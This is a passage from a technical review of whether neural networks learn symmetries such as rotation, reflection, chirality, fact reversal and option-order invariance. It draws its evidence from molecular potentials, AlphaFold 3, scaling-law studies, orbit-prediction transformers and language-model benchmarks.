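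Squaring PET's ratios gives about 1% for energy, 10% for forces and 7% for stress, similar to the results for the finished Proteína and VoxMol. This conversion is rough, because a median over many structures can differ from a share of the total loss, which a few large errors can dominate. PET's forces still differ from EScAIP's, probably because EScAIP uses rotation-invariant features.

### Who supplies the symmetry

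Engineers supplied the symmetry in all these networks. For Proteína, VoxMol and PET, they knew from physics that orientation doesn't matter, so they randomly rotated the training examples. EScAIP's engineers built most of the symmetry into its features. Random rotation covers every orientation of each training molecule, so the networks never had to infer how one molecule behaves in an unfamiliar orientation from how others behave. Perin and Deny's networks mostly failed at that task.

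The results show that gradient descent can learn a known symmetry, often quickly, when the training data fully reflect it, but not that a network would discover rotation symmetry on its own. To test that, researchers could train on molecules in a fixed alignment, like the one that Lawrence and colleagues detected in QM9, and rotate only some kinds of molecule. A network that had learned the general rule would also handle rotated versions of the other kinds.

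### Testing 64 trained potentials

A network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them is called an interatomic potential. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained ones against properties that any correct potential must have. For rotation, they took a cluster of 13 atoms, turned it in eight random ways, and measured the average change in energy (d_E) and in the back-rotated forces (d_F). The score is

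S = exp(−(d_E / 1 meV + d_F / 1 meV/Å))

where meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt and Å is a ten-billionth of a metre. They averaged the scores over clusters of ten different elements.

In a second test, for mirror symmetry, the researchers computed the stress in a small crystal and in its inverted image. The two stresses should be equal, so the researchers measured the difference as a percentage of the stress. A difference of 0.1% gives a score of 0.37, and larger differences quickly bring the score close to zero.

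| Potential | Rotation symmetry | Rotation score | Mirror score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 (large) | built in | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | built in | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| DPA-4-Pro | built in | 0.994 | 0.035 |
| PET-OAM-XL | learned | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| PET-MAD-S | learned | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| ORB-v3 (conservative, inf) | learned | 0.000 | 0.422 |

The scale is extremely strict, so the zeros don't necessarily mean complete failure. One of the potentials that Hänseroth and Dreßler adapted to a particular material had a force error of 55 meV/Å, which they treat as a good result. If a potential with that accuracy had an equivariance error a tenth as large, its rotation score would be at most exp(−5.5), or 0.004. A score near zero is compatible with the modest equivariance errors that Domina and colleagues measured in PET. The test reliably detects that the symmetry isn't exact, but beyond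 a few meV it can't distinguish a small violation from a large one.

Rounding also affects the scores. Only 14 of the 64 potentials, all from the MACE and DPA families, can calculate in double precision, so the others have larger rounding errors. These errors may explain why the two versions of MatterSim scored only 0.90 and 0.82 even though their inputs don't change under rotation. Rounding can't explain the scores of zero, because NequIP also runs in single precision and scored 0.997. Although EquiformerV2 is nominally equivariant, two versions of it scored 0.05 and 0.02, probably because some of its operations respect rotation only approximately.

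Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend adding rotated structures to the training data as an easy remedy. This may reduce the error, but it is unlikely to produce a near-perfect score on this scale, because PET is already trained on random rotations and still scores zero.

A potential can be exactly symmetric and still be unreliable. Retraining all the weights of a small MACE model on a narrow dataset reduced its force errors on the material in that dataset and left its built-in symmetries intact. But in the retrained model's simulation of a related sulfur crystal, the temperature rose from 300 to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140.

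### Mirror symmetry

A molecule also has the same energy as its mirror image, but no rotation can turn one into the other. A network can therefore respect rotation symmetry without respecting mirror symmetry. DPA-4-Pro, for example, has a rotation score of 0.994 and a mirror score of 0.035.

Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude that large-scale pretraining can teach a model mirror symmetry that its architecture doesn't enforce, but doesn't always do so. Several large pretrained models scored below 0.2, which is good evidence that pretraining can fail to teach it. The evidence that it can succeed is weaker, because it comes from potentials whose violations are no larger than rounding errors. Such precision usually comes from the architecture, since a learned symmetry normally leaves some error.

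The intermediate scores may be better evidence that training can teach a model the symmetry. If PET-OAM-XL had violated mirror symmetry equally for all ten elements, its score of 0.30 would correspond to a difference of about 0.12% of the stress. If the violations were uneven, the average difference would be larger. However, PET's engineers supplied this symmetry too, by including reflections as well as rotations in its training. Averaging the stress over a crystal and its inverted image removes the violation but requires twice the computation.

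### AlphaFold 3 and handedness

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Amino acids come in an L form and a mirror-image D form, and living cells build proteins almost entirely from the L form. Chemists are interested in short chains of D-amino acids, called D-peptides, partly because the body's enzymes break them down less easily.

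AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Its predecessor had special components for handling rotations, but in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) found that the new architecture didn't need built-in rotation symmetry. They randomly rotated and shifted the molecular structures during training instead, and the system was more accurate than earlier specialized tools on most types of molecule.

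On a benchmark of 428 small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness somewhere in the molecule. This happened even though the input included a reference structure with the correct handedness and the researchers penalized handedness errors when choosing among predictions. In one case, AlphaFold 3 returned a sugar-like molecule in which a single atomic centre had the wrong handedness.

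The rate varies widely between kinds of molecule. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* points out that the original publication didn't break the overall 4.4% down by type. Sugars have many chiral centres, and a summary on the research site Synapse Social reports errors, mostly of handedness, in 85.8% of 900 carbohydrates that AlphaFold 3 predicted.

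D-peptides are the most informative case. *Has AlphaFold 3 Solved the Protein Folding Problem for D-Peptides?* reports 3,255 experiments in which the input specified D-amino acids binding to an ordinary L-protein. AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong 51% of the time, about the same as random guessing for each amino acid. Using more random seeds didn't help, and its confidence scores didn't distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

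*HighRes_Builder*, a 2026 study of non-standard amino acids, found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the correct handedness about 64% of the time and consistently turned D forms into L forms. The two studies differ on whether the errors are random or biased towards L, perhaps because they tested different molecules. But both found that AlphaFold 3 often ignores the handedness given as input. This is a spurious invariance, because changing an amino acid from L to D should change the predicted structure.

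The likely cause is that known protein structures contain very few D-amino acids, so a network can fit nearly all the structures by producing the L form and ignoring which form the input specifies. Training on random rotations doesn't help, because no rotation turns an L-amino acid into a D-amino acid. AlphaFold 3 thus learned rotation symmetry from the rotated examples, but also learned a regularity of natural proteins to which its training data contained few exceptions.

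Adding mirror images to the training data would only partly solve the problem. Reflecting a natural complex turns both the protein and the peptide into their D forms, so it never produces the D-peptide bound to an L-protein that drug designers want. *Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors for Hetero-Chiral Protein-Peptide Interaction Design* (2026) reports that several networks that respected mirror symmetry reflected their output when the input was reflected, which did not help with mixed pairs. Networks with no built-in preference for one hand produced peptides that mixed L and D forms.

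Engineers also designed the remedies that have worked so far. The study's network, PepMirror, has additional features that distinguish left from right. It was trained only on L-peptides bound to L-proteins, yet it produced D-peptides with more consistent handedness than the networks it was compared with. Boltz-1x, a system modelled on AlphaFold 3, instead steers its predictions away from incorrect handedness and overlapping atoms while it generates them, according to EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute.

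## Comparisons of built-in and learned symmetry as training grows

Researchers have compared built-in and learned symmetry at increasing scale, with conflicting results. PET and AlphaFold 3 learned rotation symmetry from rotated examples and performed well without having it built into their architecture. If more data and computing power generally make built-in symmetry unnecessary, networks can probably acquire such structure from examples. But if equivariant architectures stay ahead however long training lasts, learning the symmetry seems to use up data or computation that the rest of the task needs.

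### Sharing weights over four rotations

An engineer can build quarter-turn symmetry into a layer by making it use the same weights in four positions. Take a picture with only four pixels, arranged in a square and listed clockwise as (5, 3, 0, 1). A clockwise quarter turn changes the list to (1, 5, 3, 0). An ordinary layer with four outputs has 16 independent weights, one for each pairing of a pixel with an output. The equivariant layer has just four, here (2, 1, 0, 0), and shifts them by one place for each new output:

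| Weights | Output for (5, 3, 0, 1) | Output for (1, 5, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 13 | 7 |
| 0, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 13 |
| 0, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | 7 | 1 |

Turning the picture moves every output down one place and the last to the top. This happens with any four weights, because the table of weights is circulant, like the matrices that the kernel algorithm learned for modular addition. The sum of the outputs is invariant, at 27 for both pictures. Each weight is used in four multiplications, so the layer has a quarter of the weights of an ordinary one but does as much arithmetic.

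Molecules can point in infinitely many directions, so a layer can't hold a copy of the weights for each one. Equivariant networks for molecules instead give every feature an angular order and combine features only through tensor products, which account for how each feature rotates. This rules out many standard operations. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the example of ReLU. A half turn changes the arrow (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which ReLU then changes to (0, 0), but applying ReLU first and then the half turn gives (−1, −1).

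Tensor products require a lot of computation. According to Abbott and colleagues, the computation in the simplest version grows with the sixth power of the highest angular order, so going from order 2 to order 4 multiplies it by 64. Faster versions reduce the growth to the third power, so the same change multiplies the computation by 8. Engineers therefore rarely use features above order 4, which can limit what the network can learn.

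Abbott and colleagues demonstrated this limit on slightly disordered gold crystals. They trained networks on one arrangement of 64 atoms to predict electronic quantities with angular orders up to 6, then tested them on 99 other arrangements. Each atom's neighbours form a nearly octahedral pattern, in which features of orders 1 to 3 almost cancel out. When the features of an equivariant network called MACE stopped below the order of the target, its predictions for new arrangements were often no better than predicting zero. MACE succeeded once its features reached the target's order. The unconstrained PET learned every order, though its smallest version needed separate output layers for each order to do so. The smallest PET ran 1.7 times as fast as a MACE model of the same size with all the necessary features.

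Equivariant networks may also be harder to train. Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026) cite growing evidence for this in *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, although their own results mostly concern the drawbacks of the alternative, data augmentation.

### Colliding objects

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one that has rotations, reflections and shifts built in. Given three to ten simulated rigid objects at two moments, the networks predicted the objects' positions at the next. Gravity was part of the input and rotated with the scene, so the symmetry was exact.

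One experiment used a fixed amount of computation and varied the number of different training examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the equivariant transformer did much better than the standard one. Applying random rotations and other symmetry transformations to the examples closed this gap when training repeated them thousands of times. The transformations made no difference when the network saw each example only once, since every example was already new.

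Even with practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the unconstrained one for the same amount of computation, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Augmentation can therefore make up for missing data and still leave the unconstrained network less computationally efficient.

To tell whether such a lead will last, researchers fit a scaling law to the results:

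error = F / C^γ

C is the amount of computation, F sets the starting error, and the exponent γ determines how quickly the error falls. Suppose network A has an exponent of 0.15, so that a hundred times more computation halves its error. Network B has the same exponent but starts with half the error. Network C starts with the same error as network A but has an exponent of 0.30.

| Computation | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
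|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

A's error is always twice B's. A's error equals C's at first, then becomes twice as large, then four times as large. Built-in symmetry gives a fixed advantage if it improves only F, but the advantage grows with scale if it improves γ.

Brehmer and colleagues found the first pattern. The exponents were 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, and their confidence intervals overlapped. If these exponents were exact and held at larger scales, the standard transformer would catch up at around 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times more than in the largest experiment. However, the difference in exponents may be noise.

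The advantage also depends on how one counts computation. Brehmer and colleagues counted idealized arithmetic operations, but runs with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently. With an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. If the equivariant transformer took ten times as long for the same number of operations, nearly all of its advantage would disappear.

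### Exponents for force fields

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found the second pattern. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. All four pass information between neighbouring atoms, and three of them have rotation symmetry built in.

| Network | Geometric features | Exponent | Error left after ten times more computation |
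|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw coordinates | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | single numbers and arrows | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | features of higher angular order | 0.40 | 40% |

The advantage of the more elaborate equivariant networks grew with scale whether the researchers counted operations or hours on identical processors, so slow software can't explain the result.

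Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that engineers shouldn't leave a network to discover symmetry by itself, but the table supports a narrower conclusion, because most of the difference in exponents seems to come from how much geometry the features can express. Moving from the unconstrained network to EGNN, which enforces the symmetry, raised the exponent by only 0.03. The exponent for eSEN, which also enforces it, was another 0.23 higher. Raising the highest angular order within eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent without making the network any more symmetric.

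Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over several rotations brings them much closer to symmetry, but this lowered the error only by a constant factor, and the benefit soon levelled off. The network's poor scaling exponent is therefore probably not due to its predictions varying with orientation. It could still be using much of its capacity to process each orientation separately.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also added a penalty for wrong answers on five rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent stayed at about 0.14, and each training step took six times as much computation. In another experiment, they trained on 1% of the data, repeated 100 times. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its error stopped following the scaling law. Augmentation restored the exponent it had with fresh data, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

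### Unconstrained networks at larger scale

In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues trained a 730-million-parameter version of PET on three large databases of materials. It scored 0.924 out of 1 on a benchmark for identifying stable crystals, against 0.925 for eSEN. Its error on a measure related to crystal vibrations was lower than eSEN's, 0.119 against 0.170. The researchers averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations, but this mattered only for the predicted shapes of crystals.

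Bigi and colleagues also trained a smaller PET on SPICE, a collection of molecules. It had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of the test set and lower force errors on all but two, water and amino acids in solution. PET went through the training data three times as often as eSEN, which suggests that learning the symmetry takes extra training. Bigi's group estimates that the total compute was similar because each pass took less, but they inferred this from the speed of the finished networks, since eSEN's training time isn't public.

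The number of examples needed to learn a symmetry also explains why engineers build in some symmetries and leave others to be learned. Suppose a network needs examples about 0.1 Å apart to capture relevant changes, and the farthest atom that matters is 4 Å from the center of rotation. Dividing the surface of a sphere of that radius into patches 0.1 Å wide gives 4π × 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000 rotations. This is probably too low, because it counts only the directions in which one atom can lie. The molecule can also be turned to roughly 250 positions about each direction, for a total of about five million rotations. Large datasets help because they contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

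Learning that identical atoms are interchangeable would be far harder. Thirty neighbours can appear in 30! orders, which is more than 10³². PET therefore has this symmetry built in, and its output is also independent of the molecule's position by design. The standard transformer of Brehmer and colleagues is also built to ignore the order of its inputs and to keep every object rigid. "Unconstrained" in these comparisons means without built-in rotation symmetry, so even if such networks won every comparison, that wouldn't show that they can learn every symmetry of a physical system.

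*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tests a method between augmentation and built-in symmetry. Its transformer, TransIP, is trained alongside a small second network that takes a molecule's features and a rotation and predicts the features of the rotated molecule. A penalty on wrong predictions encourages the transformer to learn features that change predictably when the molecule is rotated.

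With a million training molecules, TransIP's force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 meV/Å for the same transformer with ordinary augmentation. This comparison probably makes augmentation look worse than it is. In a related experiment with four million molecules, the augmented transformer's force error rose from 180 to 485 meV/Å as the network got larger, which suggests a problem with the short training runs.

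After longer training, the largest TransIP had a force error of 14.7 meV/Å. Two versions of eSEN, an equivariant network, had errors of 11.1 and 6.8. TransIP came close to the accuracy of a small equivariant network and ran faster, processing about 25,000 atoms per second compared with 15,000 for a small eSEN.

The compute a network needs to run matters because a simulation may call it millions of times. When Abbott and colleagues predicted electron densities, their large PET model fitted 14 times as many atoms on one processor as the equivariant NequIP did. When trained on a better-chosen target, PET was also more accurate than NequIP and used about a third of the compute per atom. No NequIP model has been trained on that target, so PET's advantage may not come entirely from its architecture.

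Equivariant software is also improving. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) describes NequIP simulations of up to 102.5 million atoms, run with specialized code on up to 256 processors. *FACTO* (November 2026) introduces an equivariant design that uses angular orders up to 6. It saves time by doing most of the heavy arithmetic once per atom instead of once per pair of neighbouring atoms. Its largest version was only modestly better than the next largest, and it is unclear whether the architecture or the training method was responsible.

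### The price of high precision

An unconstrained network can match an equivariant one on average error and still be too asymmetric for some purposes. Klintebäck and colleagues calculated how quickly augmentation removes this asymmetry in models made of polynomials, which are simple enough for exact proofs. With T random rotations of the training data, the asymmetry shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rotations.

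A carefully chosen set of rotations can remove the asymmetry completely. For rotations in a plane, eight evenly spaced angles cancel every unwanted wave up to frequency seven, just as the waves on the chair's orbit average to zero. A wave of frequency eight has the same value at all eight angles, so it doesn't cancel. In three dimensions, the number of rotations must grow at least as fast as the cube of the polynomial's degree. Klintebäck and colleagues list sets of 300 rotations for degree 9, 12,648 for degree 21 and 207,576 for degree 51.

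Whether this precision is necessary depends on the use. If energy doesn't depend on orientation, an isolated system conserves its angular momentum. Even a small dependence on orientation lets angular momentum drift, and in a chaotic system the resulting error can grow exponentially. Klintebäck and colleagues observed the drift in a ten-million-step simulation of three particles on a circle. To find a molecule's resting shape, by contrast, a network only needs accurate forces near that shape. The error in the shape is then proportional to the error in the forces, whether or not the network is symmetric.

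Engineers can also reduce the asymmetry after training. Bigi and colleagues recommend giving the molecule a new random orientation at every step of a simulation, so that the errors don't build up in one direction. This adds almost no computation. Averaging several networks trained from different random starts also works, but Abbott and colleagues found that the equivariance error fell only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of networks. That is the same rate as for random rotations of the training data, and each additional network requires as much computation as the first.

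Even tiny asymmetries can change a result. Titanium atoms can form a cubic crystal that is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant network predicts no force pushing the perfect crystal towards any particular distortion, so a search for a stable arrangement stays there. PET's small symmetry errors pushed the crystal into a more stable arrangement. Bigi and colleagues consider this harmless or even useful, but it would mislead someone who wanted to study the cubic crystal.

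### Why the results differ

Brehmer and colleagues disagree with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh about whether built-in symmetry changes the exponent, but the two groups studied different tasks. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that, for colliding objects, the equivariant transformer can represent free movement very efficiently but must detect collisions in much the same way as an ordinary network. That could give it a fixed advantage. Forces between atoms depend on angles more intricately, so richer geometric features may keep helping as networks grow.

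The researchers who found unconstrained networks competitive also used stronger ones. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic design because plain transformers were unstable in their experiments, and they kept every network small enough to fit on a single processor. PET compares all the connections around an atom with one another, which gives it access to angles, and Bigi and colleagues trained it on far larger hardware. We can therefore infer little about PET from the basic design's exponent of 0.14. Bigi and colleagues compared finished networks, so their results don't show which network's error would fall faster with more computation.

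Tuning may also matter, because people usually know best how to train their own designs. Brehmer et al. and Bigi et al. each reported good results for an architecture that members of their own group had developed. A cleaner experiment would change only the symmetry. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) comes closer by including networks with the wrong symmetry built in, whose orbits are the same size as those of the correct symmetry. If only the correct symmetry helps, the benefit can't come just from sharing weights.

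### What a low error reveals about the network

If a network's squared error on randomly rotated test molecules is tiny, its outputs must be nearly equivariant on those molecules, because Shen and colleagues proved that the squared error includes the equivariance error. This doesn't follow if the test molecules have a standard alignment.

The conclusion also doesn't extend to molecules unlike those in the test. In *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, Ananth and Yue (2026) prove that a potential can have extremely small average errors and still produce badly wrong simulations. Their proof adds a false low-energy region where there is almost no training data. A simulation that starts inside it can stay trapped for a time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Under some assumptions, the long-run behaviour can be wrong even if the potential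 respects rotations and reflections exactly. These worst cases were built for the proof and don't show that any existing potential fails this way.

Abbott and colleagues found a milder problem in a real network. The network, PET, predicted how thousands of molecules absorb and scatter light, and its few bad predictions mostly involved kinds of chemistry rare in the training set. Those predictions also depended on the molecule's orientation more than ten times as strongly as the good ones. For one molecule, the match with the correct spectrum varied from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on its orientation. Averaging over orientations did not bring the predicted spectrum closer to the correct one. The broken symmetry was probably a result of PET modeling the molecule poorly, and training with random rotations had not given it a rule that held equally well for unfamiliar chemistry.

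A low error reveals even less about a network's internal computation, because separate machinery for each orientation could give the same outputs. Elhag and colleagues looked for a shared internal rule in TransIP by fitting a single matrix to convert any molecule's features into those of its rotated copy. The matrix, fitted on 100 molecules, accounted for most of the change. This is better evidence of a shared rule than a low force error, though it would be stronger if the matrix also worked on molecules not used to fit it. TransIP's training also rewarded predictable changes in the features, so the result doesn't show that a network trained only to predict energies and forces would learn the same kind of rule.

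## Tests on language models and on networks trained to predict simulated worlds

Engineers taught most molecular networks rotation symmetry by randomly rotating the training examples. A network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a planet's next position or the next word of a text, has no such changes made to its data, so it must learn any symmetry from the sequences themselves.

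### Planetary orbits

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r² in every solar system, where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If two systems have the same masses and distance, the force is equally strong in both, however different the orbits are. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn this law from orbits alone.

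They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained the transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance. They then examined what the network could easily learn next, using a test they call an inductive bias probe:

1. Choose a simple function of a system's state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
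2. Fine-tune the network on 100 examples of this function.
3. Record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 functions, and check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions.

A network that had organized orbits by their physical state would pass the test, but the transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

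Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law all five times when applied to a predictor that had access to the true state.

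Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But they drew all five samples at random from one test set, so a simpler interpretation is that no short formula fits the transformer's predictions. Either way, the transformer had not learned one law it could apply to a new task.

They found something similar in the board game Othello, where the same moves in different orders can lead to the same board. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. But on new tasks, it treated different routes to the same board no more consistently than an untrained transformer did (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). Several other kinds of network did improve with training. All of them were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. Training encourages this spurious invariance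 because the network only has to predict the next move.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to choices in the training. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an arbitrary symbol. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, much as networks trained on modular addition have to learn how the numbers are related. It learned this only roughly, which makes distances hard to calculate. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its symbol had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

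Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers as coordinates instead. Small errors then built up quickly when the network extended its own predictions, so the researchers added noise to the training inputs to make the network more robust to them. With both changes, the network predicted orbits better than the version with symbols, but it still didn't learn Newton's law. It learned something closer to Johannes Kepler's earlier description, in which planets move along ellipses.

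The outcome depended on how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the force rose to 0.999 and the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason is visible in the standard approximation for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

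The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so only the acceleration is left to calculate, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow it, and this gave more accurate long-range predictions. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour the less general description.

This reply has limits. Every sun in the new simulations has the same mass, but in the original data the masses vary tenfold and aren't included in the sequences. The two-position network can work out how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its sun pulls on it, so it couldn't predict the original data accurately. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with linear probes, which show that a network computes the force but not that it would use the law in a new task. They also chose two positions because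 they already knew the form of Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the force test to three 2025 language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from a solar system and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the others. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model could fail the test even if it could apply Newton's law to numbers labeled as forces.

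### Reversing a fact

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models learn that identity is symmetric, meaning that if A is B, then B is A. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came first in one group of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another. The table shows how often the largest model answered new questions correctly.

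| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the facts with the name first, the researchers also checked the probabilities the model assigned to names. Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set.

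The training set included a third group of facts that appeared in both orders, so it had complete orbits for some facts and partial orbits for others, as with Perin and Deny's rotated digits. The complete orbits again didn't help with the partial ones. Larger models and a larger dataset made no difference.

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. These models learn to predict each word from the words before it. Gradient descent on "A is B" changes how the model processes A so that B becomes more likely to follow. That step doesn't require the model to predict A from B, so the way it processes B may not change.

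The models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt. If the prompt states that A is B, GPT-4 easily infers that B is A, probably because it can look back from B to A in the text. So the model can apply the symmetry while reading, but training doesn't apply it to the facts stored in the weights. This complicates tests of newer models, because a model that searches the web or writes out candidate answers can bring the fact into its prompt and reverse it there.

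GPT-4 showed a similar gap when asked about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold personal information.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a statement correctly sometimes requires inverting the relation as well as swapping the names. The reverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". A model that only swapped the names would produce the false statement "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise".

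Most remedies train the model in the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) augmented the data by training models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved reversal. Another option is to change what the model predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, against 0% for Llama, which predicts the next word.

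These remedies don't seem to teach the symmetry itself. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on four reversal tests. Models succeeded only when training had required them to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Evidence from inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions as separate facts, whereas a person would learn them as one.

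### Reordering the options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question shouldn't affect the answer, unless the options include one such as "all of the above". Researchers can test this more thoroughly than most symmetries, because a short list has few possible orders.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test that presented three-option questions about social bias with the options in all three rotations. On average, using one fixed rotation changed the measured abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between abstaining and answering depending on the order of the options. Switches in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so most of the broken symmetry does not show up in the average.

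Results on stronger models are mostly averages. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put five options in random order and recorded 29,580 answers from Anthropic's Claude on scenarios of military escalation. Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. The difference is about 620 answers, far too many to be chance. The bias is small, but the average doesn't show how many individual decisions would change if the options were reordered.

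*Selecting or Solving?* (November 2026) studied models that choose among proposed answers to questions about videos. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and another leading model, Muse, showed no significant preference for or against option A once the researchers accounted for the proposed answers. The researchers concluded that position bias is smaller in the best models but doesn't disappear. Option A always came first, so the study couldn't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position.

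Engineers can reduce the problem by asking the question several times with the options in different orders and taking a vote. A vote over every possible order would make the result invariant (ties aside), just as averaging over all rotations does for an image network. *PageRecall* (2026) tried a few orders in a system that answers questions about research papers. Voting raised the number of correct answers from 42 to 46 out of 50, but the number of times the system chose the last of the four options fell only from 22 to 20. The test is too small to measure the benefit reliably.

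### Renaming people and changing numbers

If Sara has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 2 pencils, she has 3 × 4 − 2 = 10 left. The answer is the same if Sara is renamed Tom. If she starts with 5 boxes, the answer becomes 18, but the formula is the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned this idea into a widely used test by generating new versions of 100 school math problems with different names and numbers.

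Changing a name in a math problem is a cleaner test than changing the numbers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers also alters the problem's mathematical constraints. For example, four children can share twelve pencils equally but not thirteen. A model that does worse with new numbers may have memorized the original problem, or the new arithmetic may be harder.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) therefore includes 341 pairs of problems that differ only in the characters' names. It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original and fails the renamed version. If a model solved 90% of the originals and 90% of the renamed problems, and its mistakes in the two sets were unrelated, 9% of the pairs would be flips even though the new names hadn't made the problems harder. The model wouldn't be invariant, but its flips wouldn't be evidence that it relied on having seen the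 original names.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. The stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording. Irrelevant sentences, which had misled earlier models, made performance collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

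Robustness also depends on how the model solves the problem. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), the least robust method was having the model write a program for a computer to run. The study suggests that if the model misreads the problem, the computer carries out the wrong calculation, whereas a model that reasons in words may still catch the mistake.

Success on this test is only moderate evidence that a model discovered the symmetry, because textbooks and websites contain the same kinds of problem with many different names and numbers. Ordinary text therefore provides the variation that data augmentation would add. It provides much less variation for the reversal of facts, since writers often state a fact about an obscure person in only one order.

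### Days and months on circles

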